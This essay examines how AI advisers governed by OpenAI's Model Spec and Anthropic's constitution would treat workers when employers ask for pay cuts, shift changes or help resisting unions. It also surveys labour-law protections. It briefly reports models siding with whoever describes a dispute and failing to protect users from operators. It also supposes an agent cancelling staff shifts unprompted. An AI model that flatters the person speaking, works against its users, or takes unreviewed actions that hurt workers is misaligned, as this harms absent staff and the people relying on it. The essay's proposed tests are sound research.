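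AI developers publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how their models should treat the different people a conversation affects. OpenAI introduced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Under the Model Spec's chain of command, OpenAI sets the outer limits, operators (which the Spec calls developers) decide within those limits what an application is for, and users direct the work. A firm's staff have no place in this chain unless they use the product themselves, but the Spec's values give the model reason to consider them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as including consideration of an action's foreseeable consequences, and care as including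 attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. OpenAI wants the models to follow the chain of command, even when some people disagree, rather than weigh everyone's interests equally and act on the result. An adviser built this way should consider an employee's circumstances, but it isn't supposed to take the employee's side against the owner.

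Anthropic published a similar document, a constitution for its model Claude, in January 2026. The Decoder reports that the constitution names three parties whose instructions Claude should weigh (Anthropic, operators and users) and says their interests can compete. It also distinguishes these three from the wider group of people whose interests count, which includes third parties. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent it. According to Lawfare, the constitution's values take priority over any other instructions from Anthropic or a user.

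So both companies have settled on roughly the position of a decent professional, who works for the client but won't do just anything to other people. That leaves much to judgment, including hard cases such as a legal pay cut that a firm doesn't need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

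### Three requests from an owner

The rules are general, so applying them to a workplace takes some guesswork. They would probably lead to answers like these:

| What the owner asks for | What the adviser would probably provide | What it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A 6% lower wage bill | Options, with the likely effects on staff and the firm | Illegally low pay, or a false story for the staff about the firm's finances |
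| Shifts that follow customer numbers | A schedule, perhaps with a warning about late changes | Shifts that break laws on rest or notice |
| Help to keep a union out | A lawful letter that gives the owner's view | Threats, spying, or a list of likely union supporters to dismiss |

In each case, the adviser's refusals mostly follow the law. When a firm is choosing between two legal plans, the rules give the adviser reason to mention the effects on staff, but little reason to refuse the plan that is worse for them.

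Mentioning those effects could still change the owner's decision, because the costs of cutting pay are easy to forget. In the opening example, a 6% cut saves 3.6. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the share of workers leaving rose by 4.4 percentage points in the American firms. If the same thing happened here, and replacing each person cost a third of a year's pay, the firm would lose about 0.9 of that saving. Its profit would be 42.7 rather than 43.6, compared with 44 under the growth plan. Staff can also obstruct a change that costs them money, as the soccer-ball cutters in Pakistan did. However, return on assets rose in the American firms despite the departures, so an honest adviser couldn't always tell an owner that holding down pay will hurt the firm.

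The union request shows how cheap advice can change who gets professional help. Fortune reported in May 2026 that American companies spend $1.7 billion a year to stop unions from forming. A firm with 30 employees can afford a chatbot even if it can't afford the consultants who do this work. US law lets employers argue against a union but forbids them to threaten staff, question them coercively or punish them for organising. It also makes employers report payments to consultants who try to persuade staff directly, but exempts advice that goes only to the employer. The exemption presumably applies if an AI adviser drafts the letter and the owner sends it.

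An AI agent poses a greater risk to workers than an advisor does, because it can act before anyone has considered the effect on staff. An owner might tell it to keep labour costs below a fifth of sales and then find that it has been cancelling shifts every Monday night. OpenAI's release note on the October update, reposted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions revised guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. An agent that followed this guidance should at least tell the owner whose hours it had cut.

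### Intended and actual behaviour

A company's published rules describe how it wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* acknowledged that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it.

Cheng and colleagues found that AI models often side with the person describing a personal dispute, even when human readers think that person is in the wrong. An absent employee could be at the same disadvantage when a boss describes a disagreement to a chatbot. The model has only the boss's version, and even an honest boss may leave out relevant facts, such as having changed the shifts three times in a week.

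Researchers could easily test this directly by giving several models the accounts of the firm in the opening example, asking for a plan to raise profit, and counting how many plans begin with wage cuts. They could then replace "profit" with "productivity", or add that nobody's pay should fall. If changing one word changed the plan, the owner's phrasing would matter more than the developer's values. They could also ask the models, as an employee of the same firm, how to respond to a pay cut, and compare the quality of the advice given to the owner and the employee.

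The employer is sometimes the operator instead of the user. Many companies could set up an assistant to answer staff questions about holidays, overtime and grievances. The worker is then the user, and both developers give users some protection that third parties don't have. Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to restrict what Claude does, but not to turn it against the users it is talking to. An employer could therefore stop the assistant from discussing pay disputes, but could not have it convince workers with a right to overtime that they have none.

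But Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiments showed that models don't always protect users from operators. A worker who asks the company's assistant about unpaid overtime should probably check the answer with an independent assistant.

### When staff have an adviser too

Workers can use a general AI adviser for free or for the same price their firm's owner pays. A shop assistant who thinks her pay is too low can ask it what the law requires, what similar jobs pay nearby and how to word a request for a raise. In the past, she might have had to find a union official or pay a lawyer.

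Information about pay elsewhere helps workers more when they have better alternatives. Suppose the owner of a workshop plans to cut pay by 6%, from $30,000 to $28,200. If the staff learn that a nearby rival pays $29,500, some will leave, and the owner may drop the plan. If the next best job pays $27,000, learning this only confirms that the owner can make the cut without losing them. Better information helps workers most where employers compete for them. It helps least in a town with one large employer, where firms also have the most room to hold wages down. In Denmark and the United States, business-trained chief executives had larger effects on wages in industries with fewer competitors.

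Workers can gain more by acting together, and AI can help with that too. Most private employees in the US have a legal right to discuss their pay with each other. If twenty coworkers put their payslips into one spreadsheet, an AI adviser can work out in a minute who earns less for the same job. They usually can't tell whether the firm can afford to pay more, because the owner has the accounts.

Legal rights to information deal with that problem, but they vary widely between countries. American law gives most workers no general right to be consulted. Employers with at least 100 staff must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. An employer with a recognised union must bargain over wages and hours, and if the employer says it can't afford a raise, the union can ask for figures that support the claim. Some American cities also require employers to provide predictable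 schedules.

The European Union goes further by requiring member states to give employees' representatives a right to information about a firm's economic situation, and to consultation about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Each country can choose whether to apply this to firms with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. The EU's AI Act also contains a duty for employers to tell workers before using certain high-risk AI systems on them, including some that allocate tasks or monitor performance. That duty would probably cover an agent that assigned shifts according to each person's sales, but not a chatbot that answered the owner's questions about shifts, even if he then made the changes it suggested.

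In Germany, staff in workplaces with as few as five permanent employees can elect a works council, and the employer then needs the council's agreement to change when the working day starts and ends. An owner who gets a new schedule from an AI adviser would still have to negotiate it. German law also treats an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess the introduction of AI, so staff can have their own expert ask questions about the owner's AI adviser at the employer's expense.

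These rights have limits. Over 80% of Danish workers have a collective agreement, yet wages there grew more slowly under business-trained chief executives, and union members lost more than other workers. A union that negotiates minimum pay can't easily make an employer share unexpectedly high profits that it has no obligation to share.

Small firms are mostly outside these rules. The Kenyan traders and three-person workshops that stand to gain most from replacing a $250,000 consultant with a $20 subscription have no works council and seldom a union. But their staff have an advantage over those of a large company because they work beside the owner and can often see how the business is doing. An owner who wants them to record faults honestly, or to try a new way of cutting, needs their cooperation every day. He could ask the AI adviser to show how each proposed change would affect each person's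 pay, then go through the figures with them before deciding.
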